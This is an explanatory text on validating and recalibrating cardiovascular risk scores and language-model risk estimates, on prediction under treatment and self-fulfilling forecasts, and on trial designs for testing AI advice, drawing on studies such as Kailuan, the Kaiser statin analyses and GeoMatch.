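*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three cardiovascular risk scores on 79,497 people from the Kailuan study, which follows a community in northern China. The scores were the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), the newer American PREVENT equations, and China-PAR, which Chinese researchers built from studies that began in 1998–2001. The participants were aged 40 to 79, and four-fifths were men. Over a median follow-up of ten years, 4,425 of them had a heart attack or a stroke caused by a blocked artery.

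Measured as a percentage of observed events, as for California, the Pooled Cohort Equations overpredicted events by 54% in men and 18% in women, and China-PAR overpredicted them by 22% in men and 93% in women. PREVENT predicted too few events in men and about the right number in women. The paper gives smaller percentages, such as 34.9% for the Pooled Cohort Equations in men, because it divides the excess by predicted events.

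Li and colleagues fitted the corrections on 60% of the people and tested them on the other 40%. The table shows the observed-to-expected ratio and, in brackets, the average gap in percentage points between forecast and observed risk.

| | Original | Level shifted | Level shifted and slope rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort Equations, men | 0.65 (3.6) | 0.98 (1.5) | 1.00 (0.3) |
| Pooled Cohort Equations, women | 0.85 (1.2) | 0.96 (1.2) | 0.96 (0.4) |
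| China-PAR, men | 0.82 (1.4) | 0.98 (0.7) | 1.00 (0.3) |
| China-PAR, women | 0.52 (2.6) | 0.96 (0.3) | 0.97 (0.3) |
| PREVENT, men | 1.29 (1.6) | 1.06 (0.7) | 1.06 (0.6) |
| PREVENT, women | 1.03 (0.3) | 0.99 (0.4) | 0.99 (0.3) |

China-PAR had the worst ratio in women but was the easiest to repair. Its calibration slope was 0.96, so its forecasts were too high by about the same factor throughout, and a shift was enough to correct them. The Pooled Cohort Equations had a slope of about 0.65 in both sexes. In women, shifting the equations' forecasts improved the ratio but left the average gap at 1.2 points, because some forecasts were still too high and others were now too low. Rescaling the slope removed most of that gap.

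Recalibration mattered for treatment decisions when a score's original error was large. Li and colleagues compared the scores by net benefit, which counts the people treated who would have had an event and subtracts a penalty for those treated who wouldn't. Recalibration raised net benefit for the Pooled Cohort Equations in men and for China-PAR in women, but made no significant difference for PREVENT.

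A correction fitted in Kailuan may not work elsewhere in China. Li and colleagues cite a study of 226,406 people in Yinzhou, a developed area in the southeast, where China-PAR's five-year forecasts were 20% too low for men and 40% too low for women. The Kailuan correction would roughly halve the forecasts for women there, which were already too low. They also cite a study of 11,169 adults in the rural north, where the Pooled Cohort Equations' forecasts were still more than 80% too low after recalibration.

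Recalibration also requires measuring the right outcome correctly. The Kailuan outcome leaves out strokes caused by bleeding and deaths from coronary disease, which the Pooled Cohort Equations include, so part of the apparent error came from the difference in definitions. Li and colleagues also estimated the observed risk using Kaplan–Meier and treated other deaths as censoring, which makes the estimate somewhat too high. Recalibrating to that estimate builds the error into the new forecasts.

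### When researchers re-estimate or rebuild

An Austrian study shows how much re-estimating adds when data are plentiful. In *Re-estimation improved the performance of two Framingham cardiovascular risk equations*, Wallisch, Heinze and colleagues (2020) updated the Pooled Cohort Equations and two Framingham scores with records from 1.7 million people who had attended free health checks. They fitted the updates on two-thirds of the people and tested them on the rest.

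The weights of the risk factors changed, sometimes considerably. Age became much more important in the Framingham scores and less important in the Pooled Cohort Equations. Even so, the AUC rose by only about 0.01. Calibration improved more, especially for people at high risk, and half the people moved to a different risk category. The study covered five-year risk, with a median follow-up of about four years, so it provides little evidence about the second half of a ten-year forecast.

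The Pooled Cohort Equations' forecasts were too low in Austria but too high in California and Kailuan, so no single correction would work everywhere.

Rebuilding is the only one of the four updates that can add missing information. In their two research studies and the Californian data, Zhang and colleagues tried adding more risk factors and social circumstances, such as income and education. Adding one at a time made little difference, but adding many at once raised the C-index by up to 0.07. Li and colleagues added two blood markers to the scores in Kailuan and found no significant gain in ranking. A rebuilt model can also need recalibrating. The American Heart Association developed PREVENT from the records of millions of people, but the model's forecasts for Kailuan men were still too low.

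### How much data each update needs

Shifting the overall level of the forecasts requires estimating one number. By the rule of thumb for the observed-to-expected ratio, 20 events give a margin of error of about 45%, compared with 20% for 100 events. If a clinic has recorded only 20 heart attacks and its model's forecasts are really 20% too high, a correction based on those 20 could easily make the forecasts worse. When 7% of people have the event within ten years, observing 100 events requires following about 1,400 people for all ten years.

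Rescaling the slope takes more data, because it needs enough events among people with both low and high forecasts. Re-estimating the coefficients takes still more and risks overfitting, where the model learns chance patterns in a small sample. If the few smokers in the sample happen to have had many heart attacks, the model will overstate the danger of smoking. Its high forecasts for new people will then be too high and its low ones too low.

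In *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* (2023), Booth, Mozumder and colleagues measured this in 4,683 American colon cancer patients. Their model of death from the cancer had ten estimated weights, covering age, sex, ethnicity, and tumour stage and grade. They calculated a shrinkage factor to estimate how much the model overstated the effects of these predictors. A factor of 1 means no overstatement, and 0.90 means the effects should be 10% weaker.

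The factor was 0.99 with all 1,176 cancer deaths, 0.98 with the 399 from the latest three years, and 0.93 with the 134 from the latest year. For a second model, of deaths from other causes, the factor was 0.90 with 128 deaths.

For a small model like this one, a few hundred events are therefore enough to re-estimate the weights without much overfitting. Larger models need far more. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million parameters, so a hospital couldn't sensibly refit it on a few hundred patients. The hospital could still shift the model's forecasts for one common disease, because that requires estimating only one number. But the model covers a thousand or more diseases, and for most of the rare ones a hospital would have too few cases to estimate even that number.

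### Using recent years to update a ten-year risk

The Californian and Kailuan corrections relied on people whose ten years of follow-up had ended, so the corrections partly reflect outdated care. Temporal recalibration makes better use of the newest data.

Temporal recalibration relies on period analysis, which Brenner and Gefeller introduced in 1996 to get more up-to-date cancer survival figures. The analyst chooses a recent window, such as 2024–2025, and counts only the events and observation time that fall inside it. Someone who entered the study in January 2016 contributes only their ninth and tenth years, while someone who entered in January 2024 contributes their first and second. Combining people who entered at different times gives risk estimates for all ten years under the conditions of 2024–2025.

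In the invented example below, everyone enters on 1 January and the risk of a heart attack falls by 4% each calendar year. Each percentage is the two-year risk for people who have not had a heart attack by the start of those two years. For simplicity, nobody dies of anything else.

| Years since entry | Who supplies the recent figure | Risk when following the 2016 entrants | Risk in the 2024–2025 window |
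|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Entrants of 2023–2025 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 3–4 | Entrants of 2021–2023 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5–6 | Entrants of 2019–2021 | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 7–8 | Entrants of 2017–2019 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 9–10 | Entrants of 2015–2017 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ten-year risk | | 12.0% | 10.4% |

For the window, the ten-year risk is 1 − 0.984 × 0.982 × 0.979 × 0.975 × 0.971 = 10.4%.

The window reflects only current conditions. If risk keeps falling by 4% a year, people who enter in January 2026 will have a ten-year risk of only about 8%. The window therefore removes less than half of the old figure's overestimate. This kind of update also removed less than half of the overestimate in the 2020 colon cancer study by Booth and colleagues.

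Pure period analysis estimates everything from the window, including the predictors' weights, so it has fewer events to work with and overfits more. In temporal recalibration, the analyst estimates the weights from all the data, then holds them fixed and re-estimates only the baseline risk from the window. In the 2020 study, estimating the weights from a two-year window roughly doubled their standard errors.

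The two methods differed most clearly among the oldest patients. In the 2023 study, which used a smaller sample, period analysis predicted too few cancer deaths among patients aged 85 and over, while temporal recalibration was more accurate. Only 315 of the 532 patients in this age group remained in the analysis with a three-year window. For patients of all ages, both methods were better than the standard model, which uses all ten years equally. The standard model overestimated the ten-year risk of dying from any cause by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for temporal recalibration and 0.5 for period analysis.

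Temporal recalibration assumes that each risk factor has the same effect now as in the older data. If a new drug protects only smokers with high blood pressure, as in the earlier example, the method will wrongly lower everyone else's predicted risk too. Booth and colleagues suggest also estimating the weights in the window and comparing them with the old ones. In their colon cancer data, the two sets of weights were similar. Weights from patients diagnosed in 1986–1995 gave the same average forecasts as newer weights when both models used the baseline risk from 2004–2005.

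A shorter window uses more current data but contains fewer events. In the 2023 study, a two-year window gave better calibration than a three-year window but less certain estimates. When a forecast allows for competing risks, each cause of death needs its own update. If researchers update only the cancer risk, the total predicted risk of death may become more accurate while the split between cancer and other causes becomes wrong.

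### Recalibrating what a language model states

The same formula works on a probability that an assistant states in text. Researchers need archived records of people whose ten-year follow-up has ended. They give the assistant each person's starting record with a fixed prompt, fit *a* and *b* to the stated risks for some of the people, and test the result on the rest. A stated risk of exactly 0% or 100% has no logit, so they must first replace it with a value such as 0.1% or 99.9%.

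*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models often rank cases well but misjudge the general level of risk. A shift corrects that error, so there is good reason to expect it to help.

*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test for ten-year heart risk. The researchers invented 20,000 patients and asked three models, all now old, to estimate each patient's risk ten times. They fitted a simple regression to each model's answers and applied the three regressions to 357,113 UK Biobank volunteers, 6.4% of whom had a major cardiovascular event within ten years.

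All three ranked the volunteers slightly better than the Pooled Cohort Equations and Framingham did, with a C-index between 0.73 and 0.74, but their average forecasts differed widely. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from those averages, using a shift with *b* = 1.

| Regression based on | Average forecast | Observed-to-expected ratio | What a forecast of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
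| GPT-4 | 13.7% | 0.47 | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 0.54 | 5.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9% | 0.81 | 8.1% |

A corrected 10% prediction would thus fall above or below the 7.5% cut-point depending on which model made it. These figures describe the regressions, which are smoother than the models' own answers. UK Biobank volunteers are also healthier than average, so the corrections would be too strong for most British people.

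A shift wouldn't repair everything that Han and colleagues found. The waist-to-hip ratio had nine times as much influence on Claude's answers as on GPT-4's. In a separate test, GPT-4 and Claude estimated kidney function to be 15% and 23% higher, respectively, for Black patients than for otherwise identical White patients, an adjustment that medicine has abandoned. Applying the same correction to everyone would leave such differences between groups in place.

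### Letting a calculator do the arithmetic

In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 30 invented patients. For the 20 patients to whom SCORE2, a European risk formula, applied, the models had to give the ten-year risk without seeing the formula. Their answers differed from SCORE2's by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points on average and were mostly lower. Because the study compared the answers with SCORE2 rather than with patients' outcomes, this doesn't contradict the high forecasts in the British data.

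The models extracted the values from the patient notes almost perfectly, but made errors in calculating risk and applying the guideline's thresholds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned a risk category that matched its own risk percentage in only 15 of 40 cases. When the researchers entered the extracted values into a SCORE2 calculator, every model agreed more closely with a panel of cardiologists. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' scores rose from a range of 0.15–0.61 to 0.85–0.90.

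This suggests that the assistant should collect the inputs and pass them to an established score, rather than have its own guess recalibrated. Researchers can then test and correct the score's calibration separately. However, *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* points out that invented notes lack the complexity of real documents such as discharge letters of several pages. The assistant should also show the score's percentage, because *Consistent but Miscalibrated* concludes that sound statistics alone don't fix how language models put risks into words.

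For most outcomes no such calculator exists, and the model's own probability is all there is.

### A new correction for every model and prompt

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, recalibrated a small medical language model on hospital records, using forecasts that looked from hours to 30 days ahead. Before recalibration, the model ranked patients' risk of dying in hospital very well, with an AUC of 0.926, but its average forecast was 31% and only 2.6% of the patients died. Fitting *a* and *b* reduced the average gap from 29 percentage points to less than 1 without changing the ranking.

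Recalibrating with 50 patients worked less well than Lee and colleagues' emphasis on small samples suggests. It left a gap of about 3 points, while forecasting 0% for everyone would have left a gap of 2.6. At a death rate of 2.6%, 50 patients include one or two deaths on average and 200 include about five, which is too few to estimate the correction reliably for patients at high risk. For rare outcomes, researchers should judge sample size by the number of events rather than the number of patients.

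The correction also didn't transfer reliably between tasks. When Lee and colleagues fitted a similar adjustment to the model's confidence on one set of medical exam questions and applied it to a set of diagnostic cases, the calibration gap rose from 7 to 11 points. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates how likely language models' answers are to be right, fits a separate correction for each model, using about 100 labelled examples.

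A correction to a model's ten-year predictions applies only to the model version, prompt and outcome it was fitted to. Changing "heart attack" to "cardiovascular disease" in the prompt changes the event being predicted, and a new version may have a different bias. Refitting is quick because the outcomes are already archived. A developer could run the same records through each new version before release, without waiting another ten years.

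People also have to use the assistant the same way researchers did when they fitted the correction. If the researchers averaged ten answers per person but a user asks only once, the single answer will contain more random variation, so extreme predictions will need to be moved further toward the average. Leakage is a more serious problem. If the model has read papers about the archived group, the correction may be too small for people whose outcomes haven't been published.

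### When no local outcomes exist

Researchers who have no local data on individual outcomes can still adjust the average forecast to match published statistics. If a country reports how many women of 60 have a first heart attack each year, they can shift the forecasts for women of 60 until the average agrees with that figure. This corrects only the average for each age and sex, and it fails if the people who use the forecasts are healthier or sicker than the general population.

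SCORE2 already has corrections of this kind in its regional versions, which differ by a country's general level of risk. *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model Selection in Primary Prevention* used the version for very-high-risk countries on Lithuanian patients, while Ferreira Santos and colleagues used the moderate-risk version for Portugal. An assistant that calculates SCORE2 therefore has to know where the person lives. Even the right version can't reflect differences within a country, which were large in China.

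Borrowing a correction from another place is riskier, since even the direction of the error can differ. If the woman's 12% forecast came from the Pooled Cohort Equations, a correction based on the Californian results would lower it to about 7%, while one based on the Austrian results would raise it. Unless someone has tested the equations on people like her, she has no sound basis for choosing between the two corrections.

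## Trials and causal methods for forecasts and advice that people act on

Recalibration adjusts forecasts to match what happened, but people act on forecasts, and their actions change what happens. Suppose 1,000 people are each correctly told that they have a 20% risk of a heart attack within ten years if they go untreated. 600 of them then start a drug that cuts their risk by a quarter, to 15%. On average, 90 of those 600 and 80 of the other 400 have a heart attack, for a total of 170 instead of the 200 forecast.

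The forecasts correctly put the risk without the drug at 20%, but they look too high because the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.85. Standard recalibration would lower them to 17%, so the next patient who asks about the risk of going without the drug would be told 17% instead of 20%.

The 17% risk helps a hospital estimate how many heart attacks to prepare for. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls this a risk "under current care", because it holds only if doctors keep treating people as they did in the data. Someone deciding whether to take the drug needs to compare the 20% risk without it to the 15% risk with it.

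### Heart risk with and without statins

In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 193,885 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California. The members were aged 40 to 75, had no cardiovascular disease or diabetes, and had not collected a statin in the two years before their forecast date in 2013. Over the next ten years, 49% collected at least one statin prescription. The table shows how many people with a forecast risk between 7.5% and 10% had a heart attack or stroke, or died of coronary disease.

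| | Average forecast | Observed, everyone | Observed, no statin | Observed, some statin use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |

Across the whole group, PREVENT was nearly right, while the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted almost twice as many events as happened. Among people who never took a statin, PREVENT's forecasts were much too low and the Pooled Cohort Equations came close, although their forecasts above 10% were still too high (17.0% predicted, 13.3% observed). Lee and colleagues conclude that the Pooled Cohort Equations better reflect a patient's risk without a statin, which is what a doctor needs to know before prescribing one. On this reading, PREVENT predicts what happens under current care, where about half of these people end up taking a statin.

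However, the comparison sorts people by something that happened after the forecast, which exaggerates the difference between the groups. Suppose a drug does nothing. Of 1,000 people, 100 have a heart attack in the first five years. Half of the remaining 900 then start the drug, and 50 people in each half have a heart attack in the next five years. The drug group has 50 heart attacks among 450 people, or 11%. Everyone else counts as untreated, including the 100 who had a heart attack before they could start the drug. The untreated group therefore has 150 heart attacks among 550 people, or 27%, so the drug seems to cut the risk by more than half.

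Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because people in the drug group can't have had a heart attack before their first prescription. Van Geloven and colleagues warn developers against selecting people this way when they build a model, and the same problem arises when they test one.

A rough calculation avoids the problem by keeping everyone together and adding back the events that statins prevented. If statins cut risk by a quarter and everyone who collected a prescription benefited fully for all ten years, the untreated risk would be about 9.6% for people with a PREVENT prediction of 8.6%, and about 5.2% for those with a Pooled Cohort Equations prediction of 8.7%. These figures are probably too high, because only 11% of statin users had the drug for more than 80% of the time. By this calculation PREVENT is closer to the untreated risk, which is the opposite of what the split suggests.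 The older equations would be right only if statins had prevented about two-thirds of the events that statin users would otherwise have had.

### Estimating risk under a stated treatment

An ordinary model estimates how often an event happened to people with certain traits, whatever treatment they received:

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*)

Here *X* stands for the traits, and *Y* is 1 if the event happens. A risk under a stated treatment is the probability that the event would happen if a person with those traits followed treatment *a*, such as taking no statin for ten years:

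P(*Y*(*a*) = 1 | *X*)

Developers sometimes try to get this second number by including treatment as a predictor that users can switch on and off. Van Geloven and colleagues use PREDICT, a New Zealand heart risk score, to show how this can mislead. PREDICT gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure drugs a five-year risk of 15%. Switching the drugs to "no" lowers the figure to 11%, but stopping them wouldn't lower her actual risk. People who take these drugs often have a history of high blood pressure, which PREDICT doesn't include, so the model associates the extra risk with the drugs. Building the model only on people who don't take the drugs would again give her about 11%, because those people are healthier than she is.

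A model that does not account for treatment predicts risk under current care, and this prediction can be dangerously low. One model of death from pneumonia predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home because of that forecast would have taken away the care that kept their risk low. QRISK3 has a similar problem because it does not account for statins that patients started during follow-up.

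A better approach is to take a treatment's effect from trials and build it into the model as a fixed number. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, developed several models of this kind from the records of 4 million British patients. Their example is an invented patient, Jane, who is 65 and has type 2 diabetes, raised cholesterol and a systolic blood pressure of 140. The table gives her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at her first visit and again three months later, after blood-pressure drugs have lowered her systolic pressure to 120.

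| Model | First visit, without drugs | First visit, with drugs | Three months later, without drugs | Three months later, with drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with treatment as a predictor | 15.3% | 17.7% | – | – |
| Drug effect fixed from trials | 17.3% | 12.8% | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| The same, using blood pressure from before treatment | 17.5% | 13.0% | 17.5% | 13.0% |

The ordinary model makes the drugs look harmful, as PREDICT does. Setting the drug effect to a fixed value corrects this at the first visit but fails at the second. Jane has done what the 12.8% forecast assumed, yet her forecast risk is now 11.1%. The model has counted the benefit twice, once because she takes the drugs and once because her blood pressure is lower. Entering her blood pressure from before treatment prevents the double counting.

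That solution becomes impractical with many treatments, and doctors' records rarely show who changed their diet. Sperrin and colleagues' final model therefore has two parts. An ordinary prediction model, adjusted for drugs that people start or stop during follow-up, gives Jane's risk at her first visit if she changes nothing, which is 16.9%. The second part adjusts this for changes in her blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. Each extra point of blood pressure multiplies the rate of cardiovascular events by 1.025, so lowering it by 20 points multiplies the rate by 1/1.025²⁰, or 0.61. Her new risk is

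1 − (1 − 0.169)^0.61 = 10.7%

By the same method, a statin would lower her risk to 12.6%, and reducing her body mass index from 30 to 25 through diet would lower it to 15.2%. Bringing all three risk factors to healthy levels would lower it to 6.2%.

### What these numbers assume

Estimates like Jane's depend on several assumptions, some of which are hard to check. The first two matter most when researchers estimate a treatment's effect from records instead of trials.

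- **People who received different treatments were otherwise alike**, once the analyst allows for everything in the records. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, note that this fails when doctors act on things they don't write down, such as how frail a patient seems.
- **Every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment.** If a hospital gives dialysis to everyone above a certain test result, its records can't show how those patients would do without it.
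- **The trial effect fits the people and the model.** A drug may work differently outside the trial. The model also needs the effect among people with the same traits, which can differ from the average effect that trials usually report. Sperrin and colleagues had to use many average effects.
- **The model includes every way the treatment works.** Jane's 12.6% assumes that statins act only through cholesterol, blood pressure and weight. When Sperrin and colleagues added a direct benefit that made the total effect of statins 20% larger, her risk on a statin fell to 11.8%.
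- **The cause of a change doesn't matter.** Lowering blood pressure by ten points through diet has to protect Jane as much as doing so with a drug.
- **Risk factors change only because of treatment.** The model doesn't allow for blood pressure that would have risen with age anyway.
- **The treatment stays the same for ten years.** Someone who stops taking a statin after a year doesn't have the risk that the model gives for taking it.

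### Checking a risk that most people never had

Most people don't follow one treatment plan for ten years, so their outcomes can't directly test a forecast that assumes they do. In their main test, Sperrin and colleagues calculated when each patient would have had an event under the stated treatment, using the same drug effects as the model. The two-part model did very well. For women, its C-index was 0.87, and the average gap between forecast and calculated risk was 0.1 percentage points. But this test assumes the drug effects are right. If a trial overstated a drug's benefit, the model and the outcomes used to test it would contain the same error, as in the early tests of the kidney-failure formula.

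A more independent test uses only recorded outcomes. The analyst stops counting patients once they depart from the stated treatment, and gives more weight to similar patients who continue. The two-part model looked miscalibrated in this test, but the test was unreliable. In one of the ten-year analyses, a single patient counted as about 2.75 million people because so few comparable people kept to one treatment. The method also got the direction of the treatment effects wrong, which suggests that the records lack something that influenced who received treatment.

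Sperrin and colleagues also tested how accurate the forecasts are at later visits, using starting points one to five years after each person entered the study. Because their data ran only from 2005 to March 2020, very few people had ten years of follow-up after a late starting point, so the team tested five-year risks instead. Between the earliest and latest starting points, the C-index fell from 0.86 to 0.84 for women and from 0.85 to 0.81 for men, and the forecasts became slightly too high. Part of the fall in the C-index probably came from excluding high-risk people who had already had an event. The ten-year risk that a patient like Jane would receive at a check-up five years from now is still untested.

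### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast is self-defeating if people's response to it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if their response makes the outcome more likely. Researchers study both under the name performative prediction. *Performative paternalism* uses the example of COVID-19 models that estimated how many intensive care beds hospitals would need. If people respond to an alarming forecast by keeping their distance, hospitals need fewer beds than predicted.

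Recalibrating repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that, in the opening example, the share of people who take the drug is always three times the forecast, so a forecast of 20% leads 60% of them to take it. After recalibration to 17%, only 51% take the drug, and about 17.5% have a heart attack. A few more rounds bring the forecast to 17.4%, where it stays, because 17.4% of people then have a heart attack. The forecast is now calibrated, but the untreated risk is still 20%. Heart attacks also rise from 170 per 1,000 people under the original forecast to 174, because fewer people take the drug.

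Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to detect because they look accurate. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) discuss coma patients. If doctors expect a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies whether or not the forecast was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some of these forecasts change the outcome, while others change only how the patient dies, because the patient would have died anyway. The records look the same in both cases, so doctors can't tell from them which forecasts were wrong.

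Such a forecast can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group, their survival rate may fall further because they no longer receive ECMO. If ECMO then improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out.

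Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its AUC rises. In their example, a hospital that gave radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer tries to reduce overtreatment by treating only the patients a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients it would help more.

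Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing tumours. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. The model predicts exactly these rates, and its AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, even though 20 more people have died.

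Conversely, a model can lose accuracy because it helps people. Giving an effective drug to the people at highest risk lowers the AUC, as in the earlier example of smokers with high blood pressure. A hospital that withdraws models whenever their accuracy drops could therefore withdraw one that is saving lives.

Calibration does reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it for treatment decisions, its use hasn't changed the outcomes, so it was useless for those decisions. Their proofs cover a simple case, with a single yes-or-no trait and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In a real hospital, calibration can also change because the patients or their care have changed,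 so a drop in observed risk doesn't prove that the model helped.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that predicted which middle-school students would fail to finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it with nearly a decade of data. The system ranked students well. About 97% of the students it classed as low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it classed as high-risk and about 90% of students statewide.

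To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores were just above and just below the threshold for the high-risk label. These students were very similar, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold would probably come from the label. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% interval ran from −2% to 12%, so there may have been no benefit. The result was also inconclusive among schools that actively used the system. This method measures the effect only near the threshold, so students at much higher risk could have gained more or less.

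It's unclear why the effect wasn't larger. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state didn't tell schools what to do with the scores or systematically record what they did. The schools may have had no effective help to offer, in which case better predictions wouldn't have made a difference.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state didn't need individual scores to decide where to send help. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts. Once a model included a student's school and district, adding the student's test scores, absences and other details improved its predictions only slightly. They conclude that directing help by school and district would have raised graduation at least as much as directing it by individual scores. Their conclusion assumes that the help works equally well for every student who isn't already very likely to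 graduate, and they caution that it may not apply to places unlike Wisconsin.

Randomised trials of similar systems also showed little benefit. In one trial of 73 schools with about 38,000 students, roughly half of the schools introduced a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absenteeism, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

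### What it takes to test AI advice

Advice, unlike a forecast, implies that one course of action is better than another. An assistant that recommends a statin implies that the drug will lower the person's risk enough to justify its cost and side effects. Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the drug, so researchers have to compare groups.

For some advice, much of the evidence already exists. Drug trials have measured the benefit of statins, so the main thing left to test is whether an assistant recommends them to the right people. Advice to change careers or retire at 62 rarely has comparable trials to support it. The table compares four ways to test advice.

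| Design | What researchers compare | Outcomes available now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People who receive the AI's recommendation by chance and people who don't | Only as many years as the trial has run | Slow, and the AI may be obsolete by the end |
| Emulated trial | People in old records who did or didn't do what the AI recommends | Ten years or more | The groups may differ in ways nobody recorded |
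| Simulated lives | Simulated people who follow the advice, and a benchmark | A whole lifetime, but none of it real | The results depend on the simulator |
| Expert ratings | Different systems' answers to the same cases | None | Good reasoning may not lead to better outcomes |

### Randomised trials

The longest follow-up of real outcomes in these trials is three years, in a Swiss study of where to settle refugees. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family, that arrived from January 2020. For half of the cases, an AI system called GeoMatch recommended a canton based on where it predicted refugees would be most likely to find work. For the other half, the recommended canton was drawn at random, which approximated the existing procedure. Both groups had the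 same quotas for each canton, so GeoMatch couldn't succeed by sending more people to places with more jobs. Officials made the final decision without knowing where the recommendation came from.

Over three years, adults in the control group worked in 22.3% of months on average, and the GeoMatch group's average was 2.2 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33). The two groups' employment was almost the same during the first year, so a one-year trial would have missed nearly all of the difference. The gap then widened. After 36 months, 47.7% of control cases had at least one adult in work, and the GeoMatch figure was 5.2 points higher.

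The trial also tested the model under a large population shift. GeoMatch was trained on pre-pandemic data, and it had no clear effect for refugees placed in 2020 or 2021. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, the gain over three years was 3.9 points. Bansak and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Before this trial, all published estimates of the method's benefits came from backtests, which can't measure how officials respond to recommendations.

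GeoMatch advises officials and isn't a general assistant. Studies closer to personal advice have been shorter. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) randomly gave job seekers recommendations about which occupations to consider and followed them for twelve months through employers' wage reports. Among those it classed as optimists, the recommendations led to more job applications but no significant change in re-employment. If applications had been used as a surrogate outcome, the recommendations would have appeared to succeed.

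*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an AI well-being coach on US college students for six weeks. *Letters from Future Self* (2025) had young adults exchange letters with a language model that played their future self, to help them think about careers, and last surveyed them one week later.

A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being. But people chose how much to use the chatbots, so those whose lives were getting worse may have used them more. The study is also about companionship, not advice. None of these studies followed people for years after they acted on an assistant's advice about health, careers or retirement.

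A ten-year trial of an assistant's health advice would have to be very large. If the advice lowered the risk of a heart attack from 12% to 11%, the trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many people in the control group would probably ask an assistant anyway, which would shrink the difference. The original model would also be retired long before the trial ended. Researchers could instead give one group an assistant that its developer keeps updating, but then they couldn't attribute the result to any one model.

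### Emulated trials in old records

An emulated trial uses existing records to imitate a randomised trial. Researchers write down the trial they would like to run, including who could join and when treatment would start. They find everyone in the records who was eligible on the start date, sort them into two groups by the treatment they began then, and follow both groups.

In the example of the useless drug, the emulated trial would start at the five-year mark with the 900 people who hadn't had a heart attack. There would be 50 heart attacks among the 450 who began the drug and 50 among the 450 who didn't, so the drug would correctly appear to have no effect. The earlier bias disappears because nobody's group depends on what happens to them later.

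Researchers could similarly test an assistant by giving it people's records as of January 2016 and asking whether each person should start a statin. They could then compare the outcomes of people who started a statin at that time with those of people who didn't, both among the people for whom the assistant recommended one and among everyone else. This would show whether the assistant had picked out the people who benefited most. Ten years of outcomes would be available immediately, although an assistant trained on later text might have seen some of them in its training data.

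The main difficulty is that people's reasons for choosing an action can also affect their outcomes. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that similar patients received both treatments, but this can't rule out differences that the records don't show. The problem is probably worse for advice about work and retirement. Many people retire early because they are ill, so a simple comparison would make early retirement appear to shorten lives. An emulated trial also tests only the recommended action, so it can't measure whether people would understand or follow the advice.

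### Simulated lives

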